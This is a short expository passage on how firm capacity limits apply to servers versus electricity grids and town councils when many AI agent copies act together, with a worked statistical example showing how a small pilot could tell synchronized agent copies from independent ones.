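A firm limit is easier to apply to computers than to electricity, because a server can refuse a query before doing most of the work, while a local grid usually has no quick way to refuse one more car charger. But many side effects of AI agents occur where no server can refuse them. If 10,000 agents each send a letter of complaint to the same town council, its staff have to deal with the letters no matter how the council's website is set up.

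*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small pilots before any large agent market, such as one on a university campus where agents manage electricity use. A pilot for the server would have to reduce the server's capacity along with the number of copies, since 100 copies cannot overload a server that answers 2,000 queries a minute. With 100 copies and room for 20 queries, independent copies that each query a fifth of the time would send 20 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Copies that all respond alike would send 100 or none, so even a pilot this small could distinguish synchronized copies from independent ones.
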